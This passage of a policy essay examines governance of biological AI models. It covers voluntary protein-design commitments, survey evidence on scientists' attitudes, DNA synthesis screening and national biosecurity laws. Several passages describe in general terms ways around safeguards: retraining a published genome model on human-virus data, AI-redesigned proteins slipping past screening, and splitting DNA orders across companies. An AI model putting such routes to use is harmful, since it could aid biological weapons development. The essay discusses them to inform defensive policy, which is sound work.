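Commitment 3, the firmest, has signatories agree to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that follow industry-standard biosecurity screening. A university could check this from a laboratory's invoices, and a journal editor could ask which company made the DNA. Carter and colleagues suggest that signatories share a list of suitable manufacturers, or that screening become a condition of publication, but they don't define the industry standard or name any companies. The promise also covers only the signatory's own orders. A developer who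 never orders DNA keeps it automatically, and it has no effect on a stranger who downloads the developer's model and buys DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

Under commitment 4, signatories support better screening methods, for instance by building AI tools that detect hazardous sequences or by joining exercises to find gaps in current checks. An outsider could see who had taken part, but would find it harder to say that non-participants had broken the commitment, since "support" could mean very little.

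Commitment 5 matters most for the release of models. Signatories promise to continuously evaluate their protein design software and to try to identify and mitigate "all meaningful safety and security risks". The suggested method is to test a system before release, resolve any meaningful risks, and limit the release if some cannot be resolved. Outsiders could look for a published evaluation, but they would not know which tests a developer had run privately or what the results were. Carter and colleagues also do not define "meaningful". A developer who releases a model after a worrying test could argue that older tools do much the same. The text partly supports this argument, because assessments should consider a release in the context of existing risks.

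The passages on openness also favour release. Carter and colleagues believe that the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks", and they want decisions about release to start from scientific openness. They say nobody should exaggerate risks or use them as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". They accept limits on access to a system with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks", and want developers to disclose those risks to appropriate audiences. In practice, anyone who wants to withhold a model has to show that it is dangerous. This is probably sensible for most protein design tools. With a new kind of model, though, a failure to find a risk may only mean that nobody yet knows how to test for it.

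Under commitment 8, signatories agree to report research practices that raise concern, which could mean telling the authorities about someone who intends to use protein design for harm. There is no designated office to receive reports. Most reports would be confidential, so an outsider who heard of none could not tell whether problems were absent or just unreported. The commitments also offer no protection to people who would need it, such as a doctoral student who suspects her own supervisor.

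Commitment 9, on communicating benefits and risks, is easier to check. Signatories can keep it by including a statement of risks and safeguards when they publish new software. Any reader can see whether the statement is there, although judging its quality is harder.

The other five commitments mostly describe aims. Signatories will do research for the benefit of society and avoid work likely to enable misuse (commitment 1), and support the response to disease outbreaks (2). They will support better evaluation methods (6), review the field's risks at regular, secure meetings (7), and revise the text and share it with newcomers (10). People could tell whether the meetings took place, but if they stopped, it would be hard to say which of the 186 signatories had broken the commitment.

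Signatories face no formal penalty for breaking any of the ten commitments. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce them, and the text contains no procedure for making complaints or removing a name. A signature also does not bind the signatory's employer, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). Any penalty would have to come from colleagues, journals or funders.

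### Why developers might write the better code

The best argument for a code written by developers is that outsiders easily write rules that miss the dangerous models. In October 2023, an American executive order introduced reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ computing operations. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, explain why the amount of computing is a poor guide to risk in biology. A model called GEMME is among the most effective at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and it can be trained on an ordinary laptop in minutes. A rule based on computing power would miss it and might cover a much larger model with no worrying abilities.

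Curtis and colleagues also show why a single standard test would not work. RFdiffusion produces the backbone of a protein, while ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and proposes amino acid sequences that could fold into it, so a test written for one may make no sense for the other. People who work with the models every day already know this, but most diplomats and biosafety officers would need to learn it.

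Reputation may also matter more in a small field like protein design than in biology as a whole. Many protein designers belong to Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that share software and hold regular conferences. They use one another's tools and probably review one another's papers. A laboratory head who publicly signed the commitments and then bought DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders would risk embarrassment among the people whose opinion matters most to her career. But they would have to find out, and much of what the commitments cover happens in private.

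The signatories are also unusually influential for a group of their size. They include David Baker, who directs the Institute for Protein Design; Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who helped lead the work on the Evo genome models; and several founders and staff of protein design companies. They can decide whether to make some of the field's most widely used models public, and they can revise their code of conduct without waiting for governments to agree.

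The five researchers building the genome model would get more help from these commitments than from the Tianjin Guidelines. They would have to consider the weights and training data as well as their published findings, and look for meaningful risks before release. If they found a risk they could not resolve, they should limit access and tell appropriate people why. They would still have no answers to their questions about training data, test results and vetoes. If they still disagreed, the presumption of openness would favour the member who wanted to publish. They may also think the commitments do not apply to them, because the title refers to protein design. The Tianjin Guidelines are broader and also give duties to the two universities.

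### From signatures to practice

Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step". In May 2024 Samuel Curtis, one of the drafters, became the first biosecurity fellow at Rosetta Commons. Rosetta Commons (2024) announced that he would visit member laboratories to lead discussions of the text. The visits could introduce it to students and junior researchers who had not been invited to sign it. He and Gray also wrote a biosecurity module for protein design courses at Johns Hopkins University, according to Rosetta Commons (2025). The consortium advertised for a second fellow in June 2025.

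The fellowship also produced some evidence about what protein designers think. In December 2024, Curtis and three colleagues responded to the US AI Safety Institute's request for views on the safety of chemical and biological models. They had surveyed people that November at European RosettaCon in Denmark, using a two-minute questionnaire linked from the auditorium screen, and then posted the survey in an online workspace for Rosetta Commons members. Between 48 and 54 people answered each question, about three-quarters of them during the conference, and most were based in Europe. The first question asked about biosecurity, and the rest used the phrase "safety and security" in case respondents did not know the term "biosecurity".

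Most respondents were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own work. About half had come across at least one publication whose implications for safety or security worried them. Respondents disagreed widely about whether such concerns sometimes justify limiting access to a protein design tool. Most did not find the reasons developers had given for limiting access credible.

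These answers give only a rough idea of opinion, because the respondents were few and all volunteers from a community of hundreds. Most of the answers also came from one conference with biosecurity on its programme, so respondents may have been more familiar with the subject than their colleagues elsewhere. Even so, the last answer is a problem for commitment 5, because a developer who limits access needs colleagues to believe the reason. Curtis and colleagues trace part of the distrust to Google DeepMind. The company cited safety when it withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, and some researchers suspected a commercial motive. It then published AlphaFold 3 without its weights. After scientists complained in an open letter, it promised to release them within six months.

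When asked in an open survey question how they had carried out evaluations relevant to biosecurity, some respondents described checking individual proteins for toxicity or the risk of an allergic reaction, but none described assessing an AI model itself. This is hard to reconcile with their confidence in judging their own work. Curtis and colleagues caution that many respondents may use models without building any. They found a few teams elsewhere that had assessed their models, but no common method and no team that had decided in advance which result would require it to act. So nine months after the launch, developers who wanted to keep commitment 5 had no agreed way to do so.

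Curtis and colleagues proposed that government agencies supply standard evaluation kits and expert advice, and that researchers commit to an evaluation plan before they build a model. Both ideas would make the commitment easier to check, since an outsider could compare the plan with what the team did. They also warned that small academic groups may not be able to run a controlled-access system. If a rule required one, such a group might not release its model.

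On 10 January 2025, about 40 people from software development, biosecurity policy and related fields met in Washington to discuss how to put the commitments into practice. Rosetta Commons co-hosted the meeting with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), the day began with a presentation of the commitments, followed by four sessions on biosecurity, preparing for pandemics, the step from digital design to physical molecule, and implementation. The recommended actions, published that June in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), concentrate on DNA screening that can cope with AI-designed sequences, studies of the benefits and risks of design tools, and regular contact between scientists and policy specialists.

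These projects are useful and follow from commitments 4, 6 and 7, but the three priorities do not include checking whether signatories keep their promises. The text also does not appear to have been revised. The version with the April 2025 list of signatories is still dated 8 March 2024, when the code was launched, and the institute's current page on responsible AI mentions no newer one. Two and a half years is not long for a code, but AI models have changed a great deal in that time, and the ability to revise quickly was one of the code's main advantages over a diplomatic text.

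### Who checks, and who never signed

The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends the commitments as concrete steps that scientists, funders and developers can take at once. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls them long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions. The article's description fits the text better, since only the rule on buying DNA specifies exactly what a signatory should do. The article also suggests that the commitments may reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations". It presents this as an advantage, but a critic could cite the same sentence as evidence that the code protects developers from stricter rules.

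A more basic difficulty is that signatories assess their own models. The person who decides whether a risk is meaningful has often spent years on the model and needs the publication. Carter and colleagues ask for assessments by experts with relevant knowledge, but those experts could all belong to the team that built the model. Peer review might catch a missing statement of risks, but it comes too late if the weights are already online.

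Funders can do more, because they can ask questions before the work begins. NASEM's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025) describes the Bio Funders Compact, in which funders publicly commit to a biosecurity review before they award money. CEPI (2026) has a more detailed template, updated in February, in which applicants score from 1 to 4 how much their AI tool could help an expert cause harm, and how much it could help a non-expert. They also describe any filtering of the training data and must justify any plan to make the tool fully open-source. CEPI can then reject the proposal, require an outside evaluation or insist on managed access, and it may pay for the safeguards.

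This largely answers the objection for teams that want CEPI's money, and it also addresses the worry about small groups that cannot afford controlled access. However, applicants still do the first scoring themselves, and a company with its own investors never has to fill in the template. The template is also a funder's condition, no longer a code that developers enforce among themselves, so it supports the view that a voluntary code works best when an outside party can withhold something, such as funding.

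Critics can also object that only senior people in one part of biology sign. Starting with them is reasonable because a laboratory head usually controls what the laboratory releases. But a student can post code and weights in an afternoon, and a postdoctoral researcher who moves to a company may never hear of the commitments again. Curtis's visits and the teaching module address this, but they reach people who already belong to Rosetta Commons or study protein design.

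Computer scientists and companies outside that circle are harder to reach. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, and the company pointed GeekWire to its own AI principles and its consultation with outside experts. Two of its staff had signed by April 2025, but as individuals. An employee of Hugging Face, a website where many developers post their models, is listed only as a supporter, which involves making none of the ten promises. People in 76 countries have built biological AI tools, but the signatory list covers only 23 countries.

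Codes written by other groups of developers could fill these gaps. The builders of genome models do not yet seem to have a code nearly as well known as the protein design commitments, although some of them have signed those commitments. No national group outside the United States has attracted similar attention either, though smaller or untranslated codes may well exist. Statements by single organisations are easier to find, and the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, last updated in July 2025, collects them. Its entry for AlphaFold 3 lists a public acknowledgement of dual-use risk, evaluations and consultations with experts. Such statements make developers easier to compare, but each organisation chooses what to disclose, and none has made a commitment to the others.

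Some of the code's backers put more trust in controls on physical production. Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church, both signatories, had called for stronger controls on DNA synthesis in January 2024 (Institute for Protein Design, *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis*, 2024). On the day of the launch, LeCun announced his support for the commitments in a post that DailyAI reproduced, but recommended regulating the machines that make proteins, "not the AI research itself".

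## The case for binding rules and checks on DNA orders

People who favour binding rules think that legal duties and controls on DNA synthesis would provide most of the protection, because the people who follow a code are mainly those who were already careful. Some of the four steps in their argument depend on how capable AI models are, and the others hold regardless.

### Why a code may be the wrong instrument

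People who mean harm don't sign codes, or they sign and ignore them. This is true however capable biological AI models are. Defenders of codes reply that a code influences the people around an offender, and the anthrax letters of 2001 support them. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American military laboratory had sent the letters, though he died before he could face charges. *An efficient and practical approach to biosecurity* (2019), a handbook from Denmark's biosecurity agency, the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, argues that colleagues might have prevented the disaster if anyone had stepped in. But this reply assumes the attacker has colleagues who can see what he is doing. Somebody who downloads a genome model and runs it at home has no such colleagues, at least until he needs a laboratory.

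A code of conduct is less effective at preventing the release of open weights than at preventing laboratory accidents. If ninety-nine out of a hundred laboratories follow a safety code, they remove most of the risk of an accident. But if ninety-nine developers withhold a model and one publishes the weights of an equivalent, anyone can download it, and the others have achieved little except delay. Suppose fifty teams could build such a model and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. To get this below 10 per cent, a code would have to reduce each team's chance to about 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real teams influence one another, so a code that changed opinion across the whole field could do better. But a release does not require malice, because the team most optimistic about the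 risks in effect decides for everyone, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

A defector can train a published model further instead of building one from scratch. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues describe how other researchers then trained the published model on data from 110 such viruses, after which it had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that evade immunity.

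The damage a single defector can do depends on how much the released model adds to older tools. So far, most of the evidence that AI helps with dangerous work comes from tasks done on a computer. Chan and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks related to virus research. Access to chatbots from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete them. In a separate study of computer-based tasks, novices with a chatbot were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both studies tested chatbots, not specialised biological models. TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, considers it an open question whether newer or biology-specific chatbots would change the laboratory result. The risk of a single defector is therefore a serious objection to relying on codes for future models, but a weaker one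 for most current models.

Careful developers are also at a competitive disadvantage. They spend computing time on tests, keep a server running for outside users, and may publish later than a rival who does neither. A code leaves this disadvantage in place, while a legal duty puts the same burden on every competitor in the country. This argument applies however capable the models are, but some promises are much harder to keep than others. Choosing a DNA supplier that screens its orders is probably little trouble for a laboratory, whereas a laboratory that withholds a popular model could lose users, citations and collaborators. A code is likely to work better for the promises that are easier to keep.

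The last step in the argument is that a code may let a government put off legislation. In 2014 the German Ethics Council recommended a commission to approve funding for dual-use research, legally binding regulations and a national code of conduct. According to the National Academies' *Examples of Activities Across the Governance Landscape*, an American survey of measures in force in 2018, Germany's science academy and main research funder responded by creating a joint committee "as an alternative to legislation". This shows that self-regulation can take the place of a proposed law, though not that Germany would otherwise have passed one. A government can also have both a law and a code. In Denmark, the agency that enforces the biosecurity law also teaches a code of ethics. This last step depends more on politics than on what AI models can do, and it has the least evidence behind it.

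### Duties that do not depend on a signature

Supporters of binding rules want the law to require developers to take steps such as obtaining a licence or an outside assessment before they release the most dangerous models. This requirement could be narrow. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says governance should address at least two kinds of harm. One is AI that greatly simplifies bringing back dangerous viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories. The other is AI that substantially helps someone create new pathogens that could start pandemics in people, animals or plants. A law limited to these harms would probably not affect most protein design tools.

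Supporters of binding rules would also attach conditions to research funding. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018), a record of an international workshop in Zagreb, describes the American policy of the time. Institutions that received federal funds had to set up a body to review certain experiments, and researchers had to identify which of their projects the policy covered. It applied to seven types of experiment on 15 listed microbes and toxins. Training a model on public sequences doesn't involve handling any of these agents, so a similar condition for AI would have to name models explicitly.

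The third demand is mandatory synthesis screening. Many DNA companies already screen orders under a voluntary industry code, but this has the same weakness as a code for developers, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen. A law requiring every seller to screen would close that gap within a country.

Screening has technical limits that a law would not remove. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which AI tools redesigned proteins of concern so that existing screening did not reliably detect them. The researchers disclosed the problem, and revised software caught many more of the redesigned proteins. Another team obtained harmless-looking fragments from several companies, and together the fragments corresponded to controlled agents. Laboratories could also bypass the companies by making their own DNA with benchtop synthesisers. A useful law would therefore cover synthesiser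 makers as well as DNA sellers, and would give companies a way to recognise an order that someone has split between them.

### How Denmark licenses dual-use technology

Denmark passed a biosecurity law in 2008 in response to a UN Security Council resolution that requires all states to control materials that could be used in weapons of mass destruction. In *Biosecurity in Denmark*, a talk given on behalf of the country's biosecurity agency, Madsen (2021) said that companies, universities and others must get a licence before starting work with certain biological agents, related materials or intangible technology. The agency's handbook defines technology as non-public information and knowledge that someone could misuse.

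Scientists first screen their own dual-use projects using *Teknologikontrol*, a yes-or-no checklist from the agency, Center for Biosikring og -Beredskab. Its questions include whether the work is likely to change which hosts a microbe can infect or to create an entirely new pathogen. If the screening reveals a serious risk, the agency examines the project and helps the researchers plan how to reduce that risk. The agency can require a licence with conditions on how they run the experiment and publicise the results, and it can demand background checks on the people involved.

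Inspectors then visit licensed sites to check laboratories and records and talk to staff. The National Academies' survey adds that the agency can inspect unlicensed institutions whose research suggests dual-use potential, and that it regularly screens publications. The agency can withdraw a licence and close a project, and violations can lead to fines or imprisonment. The government has since amended the rules described in the handbook, but SSI's *Centre for Biosecurity & Biopreparedness* confirms that the agency still issues licences and enforces compliance.

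If one of the universities training the genome model were in Denmark and the law covered the model, its researchers would have to screen the project before training began, and someone with no stake in it could set conditions on releasing the weights. If the researchers posted the weights without meeting those conditions, they could be prosecuted. Under the Tianjin Guidelines or the protein design commitments, the researchers would make the final decision about release themselves.

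It is uncertain whether Danish law would cover the model. The original order, published on Retsinformation, the Danish state's legal database, ties its scope to items on the EU's export control list. The Act, also published there, allows the health minister to extend the rules to other materials that could be used in a biological attack on people. The government might therefore be able to add AI models without a new act, but there appears to be no public example of the agency licensing one. The government would also have to act before release, because published weights would no longer count as non-public knowledge, and it could not stop the partner university abroad from posting its own copy.

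### The law in four jurisdictions

No federal statute in the United States appears to require developers to have a biological AI model assessed before release, or to require every DNA company to screen orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, which had set a reporting threshold for biological models. In May 2025 he issued an order giving his science office 90 days to revise or replace a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy DNA from companies that screen, but the office missed the deadline. The same order directs agencies to put biosecurity terms into life science grants, and an institution that breaks them can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

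California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, is aimed at the largest general-purpose models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No university biology group comes near either figure. The largest version of Evo 2, which is very large for a biological model, has 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on nine trillion letters of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ in total, about a fiftieth of California's threshold. The revoked federal order set a lower threshold for biological models, which Evo 2 would have exceeded.

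The European Union's AI Act has similar gaps. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about five times the estimate for Evo 2. A model that produces only DNA sequences would probably not count as general-purpose, and the Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. EU export controls cover more university research. The *dual use* page of DTU, a Danish technical university, warns researchers about controls on synthetic biology and related software. But these controls generally exempt information in the public domain, so it is unclear how they apply to publicly posted model weights. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require DNA sellers to screen orders, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it before it becomes law.

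The British government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful AI models. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman noted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that it had not yet done so, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no such bill. Ritchie and colleagues propose a regulator for the most advanced AI and separate defensive measures against risks from biological design tools. Separating them makes sense because a regulator for the largest models could easily miss a university team building such a tool. Britain published guidance on DNA screening in 2024, but companies don't have to follow it.

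China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, may be the broadest of these laws as written. It divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only legally established organisations in China may carry out high- and medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval for it or register it. The law defines biotechnology broadly enough that training a genome model might count, depending on how officials interpret it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research institutions that don't offer any. China appears to have published no rule specifically for biological AI models, and none that requires all DNA companies to screen orders.

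The five researchers could therefore release their model in much of the world without asking any regulator. Laws for large AI companies wouldn't apply to them because their model is too small and they have no revenue. Laws for laboratories might not apply either, because they handle no microbes.

### What a law cannot do alone

Defenders of codes can point out that legislation is slow. Denmark passed its law almost seven years after the anthrax letters, whereas the protein design commitments appeared less than five months after the Seattle meeting. Laws are also mostly national, while a model published in one country is available in all the others. These are stronger objections to licensing AI models than to requiring DNA screening, because mandatory screening gives a country some protection wherever the model came from, at least for DNA sold within its borders.

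Legal definitions also go out of date. At the Zagreb workshop, Piers Millett described a student team in the iGEM genetic engineering competition that came close to building a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. The organisers noticed only towards the end because none of the parts were on their control lists. They have since required teams to get permission for gene drives. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness. Regular revision can help. Denmark's original order, Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om sikring af visse biologiske stoffer, fremføringsmidler og relateret materiale* (2009), is no longer current, and the official record lists nine later amendments, the latest from November 2025.

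A more basic reply is that rules need people willing to comply and report problems. Madsen acknowledges that the Danish system has to rely on "a high degree of self-control". The agency's handbook notes that it is difficult to find out about dangerous experiments in places without a licence, and recommends educating people outside the licensed laboratories. Even conscientious scientists make mistakes when they assess their own work. Joseph Kanabrocki, who oversaw research safety at the University of Chicago, told the Zagreb workshop that researchers sometimes answered no to every question on a dual-use form because they didn't understand what they were working with. Codes and training can therefore make a law work better, even if they would achieve little alone.

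### How a voluntary text becomes binding

A code can also acquire legal force without new legislation, for example when a contract refers to it. But a sentence such as "developers should assess a model for misuse before releasing it" would be hard to enforce, because the parties could disagree about whether anyone had broken it. Someone first has to turn it into a duty that an outsider can check, by specifying who does the assessment, when they do it, what record they keep and who can stop the release.

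An employer can then adopt the code. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, requires its employees to follow its code on dual-use research, according to the National Academies. Kanabrocki described a code of conduct at Chicago that researchers working with the most tightly controlled microbes sign every year and discuss in an annual interview. Once a code is part of someone's terms of employment, breaking it can become a disciplinary matter.

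A funder has more leverage because it can make compliance with a code a condition of a grant. Singapore's guidelines on the ethical review of research involving people are not law, but the country's main funder of biomedical research requires its grant recipients to follow them. A funder of AI models could make an assessment plan part of the grant agreement and hold back the final payment until it receives the results. The university signs the agreement, so it has a reason to supervise its researchers.

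The university can pass the same duty on to its partners. In the five researchers' case, the two universities could sign a collaboration agreement under which neither releases the weights until both have approved the assessment. The permissive university would then breach the contract if its researchers posted the model on their own. The agreement would work across borders, though suing a foreign university is slow and expensive.

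Contracts can also bind users. At the Zagreb workshop, the legal scholar Alta Charo pointed out that owners of stem cell patents had been able to specify in every licence whether others could use the technology for cloning. The developer of a biological model could likewise forbid certain uses, or forbid users to share the model. If the weights are open, though, the developer may never learn that someone has broken the licence.

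Journals could require evidence of the assessment before they accept a paper. Revill and colleagues report that the European journals of EMBO, a molecular biology organisation, have professional editors and a board with experts on dual-use concerns. Many other journals rely on volunteer editors with little time or knowledge of these concerns, and researchers increasingly post papers online before review. The requirement would therefore work mostly by leading authors who expect it to plan ahead.

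This route covers much of academic science but is patchier in the private sector. Some participants in Zagreb worried that companies without public funding escape these controls, while others replied that many had adopted voluntary measures. The German biotechnology industry association, for instance, adopted the national research funder's code for its 330 member companies. An industry association can expel a member that ignores a code, but it can't stop that company from releasing a model. Someone with private money and no wish to publish might sign none of these contracts and face no outside check until they ordered DNA.

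## What surveys and experiments show about codes and behaviour

The case for a code depends partly on whether it changes people's behaviour. Biosecurity specialists have surveyed life scientists since the mid-2000s, and other researchers have tested codes in companies and among software developers. Most of the biosecurity surveys measured what scientists know and believe. Few included questions about what they do, and none of those described below compared scientists who had a code with similar scientists who had none.

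A code can have four effects. People may learn of it, their attitudes may change, their conduct may change, and misuse may become rarer. One effect doesn't guarantee the next. The five researchers training the genome model could read a code, agree with all of it and still post the model's weights on schedule. Conduct can also change without any change in attitudes, for example when a team thinks a code is pointless but follows it because a funder is holding back a payment.

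### Awareness of codes and dual-use research

In 2005 Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, a specialist on the Convention at the University of Bradford, reported on seminars they had held in life science departments at British universities. They found little evidence that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat, thought research contributed to the threat, followed the debate about dual-use research or were familiar with the BWC. According to Whitby, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *After COVID-19*, they reported very similar findings from five other countries a year later. Seminars are a good way to hear how scientists reason, but the people who led these seminars also interpreted the answers, and Dando has long campaigned for compulsory biosecurity education. The findings also don't show whether a code would have helped.

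The largest survey is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), a joint project with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The organisers emailed 10,000 life scientists who belonged to the AAAS, and 1,570 (15.7 per cent) completed the questionnaire. Sixty-six per cent of respondents did not know whether they belonged to a society whose code covered dual-use research. Another 16 per cent said they belonged to one, but many of them were wrong, including 85 who named the AAAS, which had no code of conduct for its members.

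The response rate was so low that the people who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. One result that suggests this is that a quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, the dangerous microbes and toxins that American law controls. The committee overseeing the analysis estimated that fewer than one in ten American life scientists could legally be doing so. Some respondents may have done the work before registration became compulsory, or misunderstood the term. But if the sample did lean towards scientists interested in biosecurity, awareness of codes was probably even lower among those who did not respond.

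Governments have disagreed about whether a code can create awareness or depends on people already having it. Australia told the BWC meeting of experts in 2005 that codes without education would leave attitudes "largely unchanged", but the Netherlands told the 2008 meeting that the main aim of its 2007 code was to help raise awareness. Whitby and colleagues side with Australia and cite the Dutch researchers who submitted work on the airborne spread of bird flu in 2011. One of them later said he had never imagined that the paper would alarm American biosecurity advisers. This is one person's recollection, and he may have known about the code without thinking that it applied to him. Still, if the code had worked as intended, its effect should have been clearest in a laboratory working on a dangerous flu virus.

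*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) also bears on what the 2007 code left undone. It presents an online questionnaire from the Dutch Biosecurity Office that helps researchers assess their own projects. The paper explains that international frameworks existed but concrete instructions for carrying out an assessment were largely lacking. A scientist could therefore know of a code and accept it without knowing how to assess a project.

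*Key issues in the implementation of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Shang, Mprah and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of biosecurity education projects, intended to find out what teaching experience already existed for anyone putting the Guidelines into practice. It estimates that at most about 100 such projects had taken place since the turn of the century, of which 26 replied to the questionnaire. Academic life scientists had organised most of the 26. Few had translated their materials from English, and few had involved specialists in ethics. The results are useful for planning a course, but the number of scientists who have heard of the Guidelines remains unknown. *Biosecurity Education in Support of the Tianjin Guidelines*, Shang and Dando's presentation of the results, quotes the World Health Organization as acknowledging that it is not always clear whether such projects have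 been effective.

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed life scientists at one leading American university in January and February 2022. They contacted 347 people, received 183 responses and kept 127 after removing those who had rushed or failed attention checks. To keep the questionnaire short, they asked each person about one randomly assigned kind of risk. The share who had received training on the risk they were asked about was 70 per cent for laboratory accidents, 13 per cent for deliberate misuse and 7 per cent for the release of dangerous information. These differences are partly due to what universities have to teach. American graduate programmes with federal health funding must offer training in responsible research, but the required topics do not include biosecurity, according to *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula*.

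Greene and colleagues included only people who directly manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses, which excluded model developers who work entirely on a computer. The survey in the Rosetta Commons community, with about 50 respondents, seems to be the only one aimed at people who build or use biological AI models. Awareness may well vary between fields. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that scientists who discussed a draft code for Switzerland thought awareness was low outside pathogen research and parts of synthetic biology. If they were right, most computational biologists would be among the less aware.

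Open-source model developers may resemble a community of volunteers more than a university department. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* is an interview study of Just One Giant Lab, an online group whose members worked on pandemic projects. The group's biosafety board had written guidelines, which seem to have helped the leaders turn some projects away. But some leaders and board members doubted whether ordinary members knew the guidelines existed, and one said they had trouble finding them. Nobody checked whether projects followed them. The study concerns accidents more than weapons, but a code for model developers could easily go unnoticed and unchecked too if its writers did nothing more after publishing it.

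Low awareness is a particular problem for any code that asks researchers to assess their own work, because they can't report a risk they don't recognise. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* makes this point about American oversight, which relies on a project's leader to recognise and report risks.

### Attitudes towards responsibility

Scientists mostly like the idea of a code. In the National Academies survey, 82 per cent of respondents thought professional societies should have codes for dual-use research, and almost 90 per cent thought the scientist leading a project should make the initial assessment of its risks. Support fell as the measures became more binding. Nearly 60 per cent would let funders require applicants to confirm that they had considered dual-use risks, but only 26 per cent wanted greater federal oversight.

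These answers probably reflect, in part, a preference for the option that demands least of scientists, but scientists do not oppose regulation as such. The same chapter cites a 2008 survey by Victoria Sutton, a law professor, of researchers at federally funded centres for biodefence and infectious disease. Of 509 researchers, 201 replied, and 93.4 per cent of those agreed that the government should regulate select agents. They already worked under such rules, and many found them burdensome. Scientists may resist a new rule in the abstract but accept it once it exists and has a clear purpose.

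Greene and colleagues asked scientists how often a typical scientist in their field should consider a risk, and how often they considered it themselves. Most fell short of the standard they set for others. Among those who answered both questions, only 2 of 31 met that standard for deliberate misuse, 8 of 28 for the release of dangerous information, and 7 of 25 for laboratory accidents. Yet 82 per cent of those asked about deliberate misuse at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it.

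These groups are small and come from one university. The standard is also rather artificial, because it makes more sense to think about misuse at certain points in a project than once a month or once a year. But the gap is large, and scientists with no interest in the subject were probably less likely to answer the survey. For most of these participants, a code stating that they were responsible would have repeated what they already believed.

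The same survey suggests some reasons why belief doesn't lead to action. Only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of these risks, and most thought these pressures discouraged it. Participants also expected dealing with dangerous information to become more burdensome as a project went on. Their average rating on a five-point scale rose from 2.39 for designing the research to 3.29 for writing it up. These ratings support the case for discussing misuse before a model's training begins.

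### Changes in conduct

The National Research Council survey is the main source on how life scientists have responded to the risk that their research could be misused for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 people who answered its question on this, 260 (15 per cent) had made at least one change to how they conducted or managed research because of that risk. The most common change was to talk less about their research (9 per cent). Four per cent had decided against a particular experiment, 4 per cent had declined to work with particular people, and 2 per cent had modified a manuscript. Among those who thought their current research had dual-use potential, 38 per cent had changed something.

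More American life scientists had acted to protect dual-use research than most members of the committee had expected. In a show of hands at a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of the 59 people who took part guessed that fewer than ten had done so. They followed the subject closely, so even specialists can be badly wrong about what ordinary scientists do.

The 15 per cent figure may be too high. If none of the scientists who ignored the survey had changed anything, the true share among the 10,000 invited would be 2.6 per cent. People may also remember their past decisions as more responsible than they were. Journal records avoid this memory problem. Editors at the American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use concerns, and authors had modified only four. Two more went unpublished because their authors would not provide full methods.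 These records don't disprove the survey, because scientists could have dropped a project or toned down a paper before an editor saw it, but nobody can verify those earlier decisions.

The changes also can't be attributed to codes, because the question was about concern over misuse and two-thirds of respondents didn't know whether their own society had a code. Not all the changes were improvements. The National Research Council warned that some scientists might be overreacting by breaking off collaborations or keeping foreigners out of their laboratories. A study that counted every change as a success would count such overreactions as evidence that a code worked.

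The results chapter also mentions a much smaller 2006 survey about law, in which all 28 scientists who responded said they had dropped at least one project because of the select agent rules. People with a complaint were probably the most likely to reply, and some of the abandoned work may have been valuable. But these respondents could name the rule that had changed their behaviour, which the scientists in the larger survey were never asked to do.

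### Evidence from companies, software and research ethics

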